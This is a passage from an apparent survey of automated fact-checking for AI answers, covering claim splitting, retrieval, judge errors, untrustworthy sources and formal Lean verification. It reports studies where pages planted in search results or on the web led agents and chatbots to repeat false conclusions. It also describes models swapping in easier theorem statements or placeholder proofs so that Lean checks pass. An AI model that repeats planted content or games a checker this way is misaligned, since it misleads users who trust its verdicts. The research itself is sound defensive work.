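| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer (8-billion-parameter model) | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| Same small model, untrained, no search | 0 | 89.2% | 89.7% | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 68.8% | 42.1% | 72.2 |

EAVer matches or beats the older systems on most measures, with about a fifth as many searches as the system that uses the next fewest. But even the best systems tested accept more than a third of unsupported claims, which is far too many to rely on a single pass. The comparison is also imperfect, because each method writes its own claims and the team scored only those worded like a labelled claim.

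A checking model that searches only when unsure may pass the census claim without opening any page if it is confident of 25,422,788. The verdict then rests on the model's memory instead of a document. On the first test set, verdicts on high-confidence claims were right 85.1% of the time. Removing the confidence rule on the second set raised searches per answer from 4.1 to 7.7, but false acceptance stayed at 36% and macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2. Skipping the search therefore did no measurable harm, at least for this small model, which suggests that many of its errors come after the search.

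### How splitting errors distort the score

The denominator of factual precision is the number of claims, which depends heavily on the method used to split an answer. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the same set of answers, SAFE produced an average of 94 claims per answer and VeriScore 34, while the paper's own method found 17.5 sentences worth checking.

Splitting a false answer into more claims can raise its precision without making it more accurate. Suppose an answer consists of one false sentence, "Australia's 2021 census counted 25,242,788 people". Checked as a single claim, it has a precision of 0. A splitter that divides it too finely might produce "Australia held a census in 2021", "The census counted people" and "The number counted was 25,242,788". Two of the three are true, so the precision rises to 0.67.

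If a sentence passes only when all its claims pass, splitting a true sentence into more claims makes it more likely to fail. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of true claims and its errors are independent. A true sentence split into 8 claims then passes 85% of the time (0.98 to the power of 8), and one split into 23 passes 63% of the time. Magomere and colleagues found similar counts when they ran FActScore's and VeriScore's splitting instructions on the same model and sent the claims to the same judge. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and a macro-F1 of 65.5 for the final verdicts, while VeriScore's produced 8.3 claims and a macro-F1 of 69.8. The team's own splitter, trained partly on whether the judge's verdicts were correct, produced 8.1 claims and reached 71.8. Splitting too little seems to hurt as well, since a system that produced only 1.7 claims per text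 scored about 66, though it used different models.

Splitting can also change an answer's meaning. If the splitter drops the year from the census claim, the judge may reject it as out of date, and the splitter's omission is counted as the AI system's error. Liu and colleagues had two large models check how often this happens. On ChatGPT's biographies, all three splitters they tested wrote claims that followed from the text about 99% of the time. On longer answers about subjects such as business and virology, the share of claims that did not follow from the text was 7% to 9% for RefChecker, 3% to 4% for VeriScore and about 2% for Liu and colleagues' own splitter. Between 2% and 9% of the claims from those answers, depending on the splitter and the checking model, didn't make sense on their own. These rates are rough because the checking models agreed only moderately on the finer judgements.

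Some statements are never extracted as claims, so they are never checked. When Wang and colleagues ran VeriScore with GPT-4o-mini, only 73.5% of the sentences that needed a verdict got one, on average over their test sets. The figure was 96.4% for SAFE, which produces many more claims. A reader of VeriScore's list of supported claims cannot tell that about a quarter of the checkable sentences are missing from it.

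Short claims may be better checked whole than split into parts. Liu and colleagues gave judges short claims along with the evidence, so no search was needed. With the larger of two judges, checking each claim whole scored an F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 for their own splitter, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. With the smaller judge, checking claims whole was ahead by about four points. Much of the gap came from true claims that failed when split because the judge rejected one of their parts.

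A sentence in a long answer may hold several facts that need separate evidence. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that scoring by claim generally worked better than scoring by sentence, though their method compares several answers from one model and uses no retrieved evidence. Wang and colleagues split a sentence only if the links between its names, dates and other items are long or disconnected. On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, their method was about as good as VeriScore at separating supported from unsupported sentences (73.8% against 74.4%, averaged over the two classes). It was better at the three-way verdict (57.1% against 51.8%), which also separates refuted claims from those that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

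### When the evidence reaches the judge and the verdict is still wrong

A final verdict can be wrong because the search missed the evidence or because the judge misread it, and an accuracy score doesn't show which error occurred. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore followed the evidence for 293 claims through every step. The claims came from three public test sets. FEVER has claims written from Wikipedia, with the sentences that settle them marked. FEVER 2.0 adds claims written to trick checkers, and AVeriTeC has real-world claims with evidence from the web. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters.

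They deliberately began with an easy case. The searchable collections contained only passages that the human annotators had used as evidence, about 50 for each Wikipedia set and between one and ten short answers for each AVeriTeC claim. There was evidence to find for 228 of the 293 claims. A single search, merging keyword and embedding results as described above, gave the judge all of it for 226 of those claims.

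The system still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong. In 56 cases the judge had the complete evidence. In the other six, either the selection step had dropped a passage or the system had failed to produce a usable reply.

The most common mistake was abstaining on a claim that the annotators had decided. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of them the judge had all the evidence. In 15 of the 33, the judge abstained. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the rules changed to "not enough information". Ten of those 18 verdicts had been correct.

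One of the 18 concerns a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honors those contributions. The judge correctly explained that the claim was false and marked the passage as refuting it, but entered "supported" as its final verdict. The program then looked for a supporting passage, found none, and replaced the verdict with an abstention, when the correct answer was "refuted".

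Four more of the 18 followed the same pattern. In all five, the judge's marks on the passages supported the right answer, so a program that derived the verdict from those marks would have corrected every one, while the rules allowed only an abstention.

The rule for reporting words did the most harm, blocking ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The program applied it to a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria goes to states because it mistook "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, where many claims concern what someone said, the four rules together cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. On the Wikipedia claims they made almost no difference.

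The judge's own 15 abstentions seem to come from a stricter standard of proof than the annotators had. In one case, the judge did not accept a passage describing a film as science fiction as proof that the film isn't horror. In four cases the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fake news site, and the judge answered that this didn't refute the event. In four others it didn't take a simple step, such as dividing two stated counts to check a percentage. The claim that the census grew by 8.6% needs this kind of step. Claude proposed these categories and no person has checked them independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

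### The same evidence in front of ten judges

Models larger than the 9-billion-parameter one also abstain. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight model families, with up to 122 billion parameters, identical passages for the same 293 claims. Every judge abstained on some of the 215 claims that the annotators had decided. The 9-billion-parameter model abstained least, on 17 claims (8%), and the highest count was 82 (38%). Models from the same family with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on 37 and 28 claims.

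The judges often abstained on the same claims. At least seven of the ten abstained on 26 of the 215 claims, and none abstained on 76. The claims or their passages may have been hard, or the labels doubtful, but we can't determine which from this test because the team hadn't checked that these passages contained the complete evidence.

The kind of contradiction seen in the Labor Day case occurred in 27 cases across eight of the ten judges. In each, the verdict field gave one answer and every passage the judge had marked with confidence pointed to the other. The marks were right in 19 of these cases. The effect of the rules also varied by judge, from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15, although this test left out the harmful rule on reporting words. A rule that uses a particular field of the judge's reply depends on how well the judge fills in that field.

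### Searching a full collection

A real checker has to search far more than 50 passages. Pavlíček and colleagues checked the same claims against FEVER's full Wikipedia collection (20.8 million short passages) and AVeriTeC's archived web pages (55 million passages). They also tried more elaborate search methods. In one, the model looked at the passages after each search and could ask for anything missing. In another, it wrote a list of questions and searched for each. In a third, an agent chose its own searches and which passages to read.

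| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, small collections | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | about 1 |
| One search, full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | about 1 |
| Search again if something is missing, full | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| List of questions, full | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Agent, full | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

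With one search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and no other method recovered more than a few of those points. When the team ran the single search again, its accuracy in the full collections was 66.0%, 51.6% and 38.0%, so most differences between the methods are no bigger than chance variation between two runs. A later run under steadier conditions gave the search-again method a small gain of 1 to 4 points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below the single search, a difference within the margin of error.

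The reasons for the fall differ between the sets. On the Wikipedia claims that had evidence, the judge got 101 of 128 right with both the small collections and all of Wikipedia, even though the search missed part of the evidence more often with all of Wikipedia. The loss came almost entirely from the 65 claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information". For most of these, the small collections held nothing on the subject, so it was easy to abstain. With all of Wikipedia, the search always returned something, and the judge called 48 of the 65 supported or refuted. The team didn't check whether any of those verdicts were justified, so the drop shows disagreement with the labels, some of which may be due to evidence that the annotators missed. Still, a checker that seldom abstains is a poor guard against claims that no document settles.

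On AVeriTeC the evidence also changed. In the small collections the judge read the annotators' written answers, which sometimes contain the conclusion, while in the full ones it read raw web pages. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages, only 39 had all of those pages in the archive, and the search returned all of them for six claims. The 29-point fall therefore reflects both a harder search and less convenient evidence.

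These results have limits. One small model did all the searching, and a larger one might plan its searches better. The team had used the 293 claims, but not the 714, while developing the system. No condition searched the live web.

Wang and colleagues did search the live web, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and they too found that more passages alone didn't help. The judge recognised only 16% of unsupported sentences with ten search results per sentence, and 11% with 20. It did better when the system took the parts of a sentence that the first evidence hadn't settled, rewrote them as a new claim, searched for that claim and judged it separately. The judge then recognised 52% of unsupported sentences, but it accepted 89% of supported ones, down from 95%. Pavlíček and colleagues' methods also searched again but made only one judgement, at the end, and Wang's results may owe as much to the second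 judgement as to the second search.

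## What retrieved sources can and cannot establish

Pavlíček and colleagues scored their checker by whether it agreed with annotators' readings of the evidence, but people who rely on a verdict usually want to know whether the claim itself is true. Retrieval can show that a document contains a statement. That statement settles the claim only if the document is also correct, current, and about the same thing as the claim.

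### Accurate pages about something else

An accurate page can lead to a wrong verdict if it covers something slightly different from the claim, as with the Bureau's two census totals. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, measured how far such pages mislead search agents, models that run their own searches before answering. They reworded test questions just enough to change the answer, then added only factual documents about the reworded questions to the collections the agents searched. Accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average across 12 pairings of a model with a question set, and by 17.3 points in the worst pairing.

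The judge has to compare the year, place and population in the passage with those in the claim, since checking whether the source is reliable does not help here. This comparison is possible only if the claim still contains those details after the answer is split into separate claims.

### Wrong and planted pages

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that run many searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they picked a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news stories, blogs or posts. They put these into the agents' search results, not on the public web, and counted how many reports endorsed the false conclusion. An average of 54.7% did when one document was planted, compared with none when no document was planted. Placing the document first or last in the results made little difference,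 and adding more documents had little further effect.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had each identified as misleading, and three of those models also powered the agents. So a model could spot a falsehood when checking one document and still repeat it when writing a report, which is a good reason to check claims one at a time afterwards. The team tried this with a second agent that searched the same contaminated results. They also told the first agent to back its main claims with primary sources or independent evidence. Each measure lowered the rate of false conclusions, but some still got through when the team used both.

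Other experiments also found that false evidence can make AI systems less accurate. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that one plausible false page at the top of the search results is enough to cause a large drop in an agent's performance, even when the agent can reach correct evidence. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 96.0% of a set of realistic false claims when it saw no fabricated evidence. With evidence from the paper's fabrication procedure, it judged 63.6% correctly after one round and 58.8% after two.

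Invented content planted on the live web can also end up in chatbots' answers. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics on which little or nothing reliable existed, published one page of invented content on each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the content they used or cited. Sceptically worded questions got slightly better results, but the difference could be due to chance. The 31% is an upper limit on how often the answers presented the invention as fact, because an answer can include planted content without endorsing it.

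### Lists of accepted sources

One remedy is to decide beforehand which sites count as evidence. Otherwise the search system selects the sources, and different systems select different ones. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. On average, less than a fifth of all the sources returned by two systems were returned by both. Ordinary search was more likely to return government and education sites, while the generative systems were more likely to return Google's own sites.

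Niwa and colleagues fixed a list of 1,397 web domains for their Japanese test set, JSFactCheckBench. The list covers government bodies, universities, registered companies and organisations, members of the national newspaper association, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. A language model wrote one query per claim, and a program kept up to ten results from listed domains. Three annotators then read the same pages and recorded the passage that decided each verdict.

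The list kept out anonymous pages, but the annotators still left 29.2% of the claims undecided, even with an average of 9.4 candidate pages per claim. A trustworthy site may cover a subject without giving the detail in question, such as the minute someone was born. The team also excluded PDF files to save the annotators' time, so a figure published only in a PDF counted as unavailable. The list works by domain, so a careless page on a ministry's site counts as much as a careful one, and a company's site can serve as evidence about its own products.

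A model also has to use good sources well. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the same claims with different amounts of evidence: none, the passage the annotators had quoted, a longer extract from that page, or short extracts from all the candidate pages. The scores are macro-F1 over the three verdicts, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.31.

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Longer extract | Up to ten pages |
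|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

When given the deciding passage, the models scored within 0.08 of one another. When they had to choose among ten pages, the gap between best and worst grew to 0.25, and the weakest model scored barely higher than it did with no evidence. The two commercial models scored almost as well with ten pages as with one. This task is still easier than real search, because the extracts always included the deciding passage.

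Showing a model the whole AI answer around the claim harmed its judgments more. The models were told to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to, but the share of claims that LLM-jp-4, an open model, labelled supported rose from 54% to 93%. The two commercial models changed much less. A checker that treats an AI answer as evidence for the claims in that answer is no longer independent of it, even if the retrieved pages are good.

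### Pages that have gone out of date

The answers to 46% of the questions in JSFactCheckBench can change, and more than half of those could change within a year. One question is whether Japan would abolish a gift-tax exemption from 2024. An article written before the decision could have been accurate when published but still be useless for checking the claim.

The usual remedy is to give the checker a date. *OpenFC* (2026), a system for checking claims on the open web, gives its model a cut-off date for the evidence. Niwa and colleagues tested the effect of telling six models the date on which the evidence had been collected. This raised one model's score from 0.458 to 0.521 when it had to choose among pages, but lowered another's from 0.695 to 0.666 when it had the deciding passage. The date made no significant difference for three of the models under any condition.

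A page's publication date also doesn't establish how old its information is, and no instruction to the checker can change that. A page published last week may repeat a figure from five years ago, so the checker needs the dates of both the page and the information. Niwa and colleagues' labels will go out of date in the same way.

### Several pages with one origin

A checker that counts agreeing pages as separate confirmations can overestimate the support for a claim, because some pages may be copies of others. Suppose a news report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one report multiplies the odds of the claim by 3, which raises its probability to 75%. Three reports whose errors are unrelated multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the probability to 96%. But if two of the three are reprints of the first, the probability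 stays at 75%, because they would have appeared whether or not the first was right.

Reprints are common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a copy detector on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many copies were outside their sample. In a smaller labelled set, most of the real copies were news-agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner.

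The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by either one report or three identical reports attributed to different invented outlets. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three. Phi4, a larger open model, accepted 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. A note saying that the reports were reprints of one wire story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate to zero but made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. These are older models, and the study doesn't show whether current ones are better at recognizing when several reports share a source.

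A program can remove the copies before the judge sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and gave the judge one report from each group of linked copies. Without this filter, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were plain and 14% when they were reworded, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 points. With Llama 3.2, the share of true claims accepted fell by 10 points. When the rewriter also invented new details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims.

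Rewording is the main difficulty in detecting copied articles. Text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. The team therefore added a test that checks whether a later report names any people, places or organisations that an earlier one doesn't. It worked well on the machine rewrites but recognised only 17% of naturally occurring articles that drew on the same source. Neither test detects when outlets report the same falsehood without copying one another.

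Medical evidence has a similar problem that text matching can't solve, because one clinical trial may produce several quite different papers. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical studies, asks reviewers to link all the reports of one trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models give such papers too much credit as separate evidence, and, as its title suggests, being able to recognise the shared trial doesn't fix this. Tracing every report back to its primary source removes the double counting, but the checker then depends on that one source being right.

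### Pages written by AI

A retrieved page written by a language model may repeat the mistake it is being used to check. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports experiments at the search company NAVER showing that AI-written pages can come to dominate search results and reduce the variety of sources. When harmful pages were added, a standard keyword search let through about 19% of the harmful content, and rankers based on language models suppressed more of it. It is unclear how often AI-written pages affect the answers people get. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) notes that earlier audits of generative search engines had not examined whether the cited pages are AI-written.

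A list of accepted domains removes many such pages, but not those that accepted sites publish. Detecting AI text is also only a partial solution, because AI-written summaries can be accurate and human-written ones can be false. It is more useful for a checker to find out where the page's information came from.

### Pages that already contain a verdict

Searches for a well-known claim often turn up an article by a fact-checking organisation. Such an article is useful in everyday checking, but the verdict then rests on that organisation's judgement, and other sites that repeat it add no further support. In a test of an automatic checker, these articles are a problem because the checker can copy the answer. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) took claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and excluded search results that came from known fact-checking sites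 or contained words such as "debunk". This left 667 claims with no evidence.

Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites for the same reason. Most sentences in AI answers have no published verdict, so their annotators had to check each claim from scratch, which cost about $7.50 per claim. A checker that scores well on claims with published verdicts may do much worse on claims without them.

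### Citations that do not support the sentence

Readers can use a citation to find a source, but the source may not contain the claim. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) put about 2,100 medical, economic and general questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered with claims citing YouTube videos. Three other models compared 11,943 of these claims with the transcript, title, description and upload date of the cited videos.

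The share of claims judged unsupported was lowest for medical claims judged by Grok 4.1 Fast (3.7%) and highest for general claims judged by GPT-5.2 (18.7%). Much of this range reflects how strict the judges were. About 60% to 66% of GPT-5.2's rejections were for claims that exaggerated what the video conveyed. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash mostly objected to precise details, such as a date or a name, that appeared nowhere in the evidence. Outright contradictions accounted for a minority of rejections by all three judges. Gemini 3 Flash classed 14% of the economic claims it rejected as describing events after the video's upload, while the other two classed none that way.

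Human annotators agreed with the judges on 80% to 95% of the claims they checked, depending on the judge and the annotator. Some rejections were unfair to the system because the judges worked only from text. When Gemini 3 Flash could also see the videos, it accepted 62.6% of a sample balanced evenly between supported and unsupported claims.

A claim that its citation does not support may still be true, since the model could have added a correct detail from memory. The checker then has to search for a source that supports that detail. Testing every citation would catch these mismatches but would not show whether the cited video is right.

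### When nobody has written about it

Search helps a checker reach more verdicts, but some of the extra ones are wrong. For *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had models write news stories with false elements and extracted the claims by hand. They asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to judge 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with up to five search results per claim.

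| | Correct | Correct, wrong reasoning | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 344 (49%) | 5 (0.7%) | 33 (4.7%) | 315 (45%) |
| With search | 482 (69%) | 11 (1.6%) | 92 (13%) | 112 (16%) |

Excluding abstentions, 9% of the verdicts from memory were wrong, compared with 16% of those with search. The number of false claims accepted rose from 29 to 68 of 532 with search, and the number of true claims refuted rose from 4 to 24 of 165. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts with search to irrelevant results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested 13,530 facts from structured databases and also found that adding web evidence improved results inconsistently and required more computing.

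The search returned nothing for 114 of Yao and colleagues' claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right on 64. The researchers suspect that the empty list of results prompted it to guess "false", which would usually be right in their study because about three quarters of all the claims were false. The same guess would be wrong about four times in five on the claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could decide, because only 21% of those were false.

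Whether silence counts against a claim depends on how likely silence would be if the claim were true:

odds after finding nothing = odds before × P(nothing found, if true) / P(nothing found, if false).

One of the invented stories reported a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. A real eruption would have filled the news, so finding nothing is strong evidence against the claim. Another story claimed there was a free rave in a park in Watertown, a small city in the same state. If nine in ten real events of that size leave no page that a search finds, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 0.9, which hardly changes them. This makes local claims difficult to check. Working from memory, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, a badly reasoned one or none on 80% of the claims in local stories, compared with 39% in national ones.

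A checker rarely knows these probabilities, so *OpenFC* treats missing evidence as a reason to abstain. Niwa and colleagues do the same, except for claims that something has not happened. Their example is the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the candidate pages mentions such an announcement, the annotators mark the claim as supported, with no link. That is reasonable for an agency that publishes its announcements, but it treats at most ten pages, none of them PDFs, as the agency's full record.

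## Formal proof of mathematical claims

If a mathematical claim follows from accepted axioms, somebody can prove it and a proof assistant can check the proof, so a checker doesn't need to find a supporting document. The check relies on axioms and definitions, which don't go out of date and which nobody can plant in search results. But a proof assistant checks only formal statements, so a person or a model first has to translate the claim into a formal language.

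### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, someone could write it like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b k m : ℕ) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces four natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on, which Lean writes as ℕ). The conditions `ha` and `hb` make a and b even by setting each equal to twice some number. The second line states the conclusion that their sum is also twice some number. The last line proves this by replacing a with 2 × k and b with 2 × m, then multiplying out the bracket, which gives the same expression on both sides.

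Lean expands the short commands in a proof script into a full proof, in which every step applies a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. Lean's kernel checks every step and accepts the theorem only if they all follow the rules, so it makes no difference who wrote the proof. A model can submit a hundred wrong proofs before a right one, which takes time but doesn't let a false theorem through. The kernel isn't trained, so unlike a second model, it can't have learned the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proof. Readers still have to trust the axioms and the kernel, which is small enough for people to inspect.

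Users have to guard against two ways a Lean file can pass the kernel without proving the intended theorem. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof to continue working elsewhere, and the file still compiles, with a warning. A model can also change the statement and prove an easier one. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, guarded against both when they tested how well models write proofs. Their program discarded any reply containing `sorry` or a similar command, then extracted the proof from each remaining reply and attached it to the original statement. Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a `sorry` in any earlier theorem it uses shows up in that list.

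Each model in this test had up to 32 attempts per problem and saw Lean's error messages after each failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 92% of 50 competition-style problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86% of 50 problems that build on definitions from larger projects. A proof of a claim gives a verdict of supported, and a proof of its negation gives refuted. Anything else is an abstention, because failure to find a proof is not evidence that the claim is false.

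Some claims can't yet be stated formally, so no formal proof can be attempted. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, collected 321 advanced problems but could state only 298 of them in Lean. The other 23 can't yet be stated because of gaps in Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems on which most Lean work builds.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel verifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions it uses, but it can't verify that the statement means what the author of the claim meant. A formal statement is faithful if it has the same meaning as the claim. Autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language, often produces statements that aren't faithful.

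Consider the claim "n minus 1 is less than n". The obvious translation is

```
theorem pred_lt (n : ℕ) : n - 1 < n
```

This is false in Lean. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers has to return a natural number for every pair of inputs, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. At n = 0 the statement becomes 0 < 0. A checker that relied on the translation could prove its negation and refute a true claim, which is a false rejection.

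Two easy repairs are to add the condition 0 < n or to replace ℕ with ℤ, the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1. Both versions have short proofs, but only the integer version covers zero and negative numbers. Lean can check either proof, but not whether the statement is the one the author intended.

The same convention can also turn a false claim into a theorem. "If n is a natural number, n − 1 is never negative" is false when n = 0. Its direct translation into Lean, `0 ≤ n - 1`, has a one-line proof, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers always gives a natural number, which is at least 0. The kernel accepts the proof, and a reader who sees only the ordinary sentence and a note that Lean verified it would believe something false.

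Mistakes like this occur in real translations too. *Beyond Compilation*, a study by Zhang and colleagues of how often machine translations are faithful, describes a textbook statement about matrices, which are square grids of numbers. It says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix, which leaves other matrices unchanged when multiplied with them. The Lean translation omitted the assumption that all the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even people who are looking for such errors can miss them.

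### Statements whose conditions nothing can meet

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible. Suppose somebody claims that every whole number between 5 and 10 is prime, which is false because of 6, 8 and 9. A translator who gets both inequality signs the wrong way round produces

```
theorem between_prime (n : ℕ) (h1 : n < 5) (h2 : 10 < n) :
    Nat.Prime n := by
  exfalso
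  omega
```

The theorem is vacuous, meaning that it holds only because nothing satisfies its conditions, since no number is both below 5 and above 10. The proof uses no facts about prime numbers. The command `exfalso` replaces the conclusion with the goal of proving a contradiction, and `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, derives one from the two conditions. The same two lines would prove that every n satisfying these conditions is even, or equal to a million.

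The contradiction is easy to see here, but it can be very well hidden. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, report a case from their project to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. One entry describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral, the points where that function equals 0. The original lists the zeros in one region of the plane by their distance from the origin. The translation ordered them by horizontal coordinate and also required the list to contain every zero in the region. But the region contains zeros with horizontal coordinates arbitrarily close to 0, so whichever zero comes first, another lies to its left, and no such list exists. The Lean version compiled, its proof passed the kernel, and every model judge they tried accepted it as a correct translation.

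### How often machine translations are faithful

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four open university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis, and had eight AI systems translate them into Lean, without proofs. A translation compiles only if its symbols exist in Lean and its parts fit together. To decide whether a compiled translation was also faithful, the researchers had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compare it with the original and grade it from 0 to 10, and accepted it only if both grades were 9 or more.

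All eight systems produced statements that compiled but failed this test. The gap between the share that compiled and the share accepted ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, but under a third of its translations compiled. A GPT-5.2 agent had the largest. It could search Mathlib, ask a specialised model for drafts and get error messages from Lean. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled and the judges accepted 57.7%. Three human reviewers checked all 67 that compiled but were rejected and confirmed by majority vote that 54 were unfaithful, so at least 23.8 of the 29.5 points are real errors.

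Some of these errors leave a condition in the statement but make it always true. One theorem states that a certain kind of function has a logarithm if and only if it is never zero and sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without touching zero. The agent's version of the loop condition includes a loop but never uses it, so the condition always holds. The agent's theorem therefore implies that every such function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false. The function g(z) = z on the plane without 0 is a counterexample.

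The agent made so many of these errors partly because Lean's error messages helped it produce statements that compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 compiled 54 statements, of which the judges accepted 45. With error messages as its only tool, it compiled 203, of which they accepted 127, so the number of compiled but rejected translations rose from 9 to 76. A model can remove an error by changing the statement's meaning, and Lean can't detect the change. The judges accepted 82.9% of translations after one or two steps and 11.5% after 19 to 24 steps, which suggests that a high number of steps is a good reason to send a translation to a person.

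### How reliable the judges are

These figures depend on the two judges, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because models often make the same errors. The researchers therefore had three people grade translations of 59 statements by another system, Aristotle, without telling them the judges' verdicts. The verdicts matched the human majority on 54 of the 59 (91.5%). The human graders confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the judges had accepted.

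According to the human majority, only six of Aristotle's compiled statements were unfaithful. The judges accepted two of them, and the reviewers disagreed about one of those two. Six cases are too few to give a useful false acceptance rate, and the 44 out of 46 result is high largely because Aristotle's translations were mostly right to begin with.

The judges' results change again when the translator is newer than the judges. The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 227 statements, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge of their translations. The counts are out of 227.

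| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected after compiling | Rejected because of a real translation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

People decided the last column for the agent. For the other three, Claude Opus 5.5 examined each rejection with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed its findings. The review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections of the two newer models to translation errors. It attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to textbook statements that were false, ambiguous or missing context, and 7 to either a judge mistake or a flawed statement. The judge, GPT-5.2, often marked down translations that had the right meaning but an unusual form. In one case it gave scores of 10 and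 2 to nearly identical translations from the two models.

Part of this finding doesn't depend on any model's judgment. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent, so at least one grade in each pair was wrong.

A simple formula explains why the same judge can look reliable with one translator and useless with another. Let e be the share of a system's compiled statements that are unfaithful. Let m be the judge's false acceptance rate on these statements and f its false rejection rate. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

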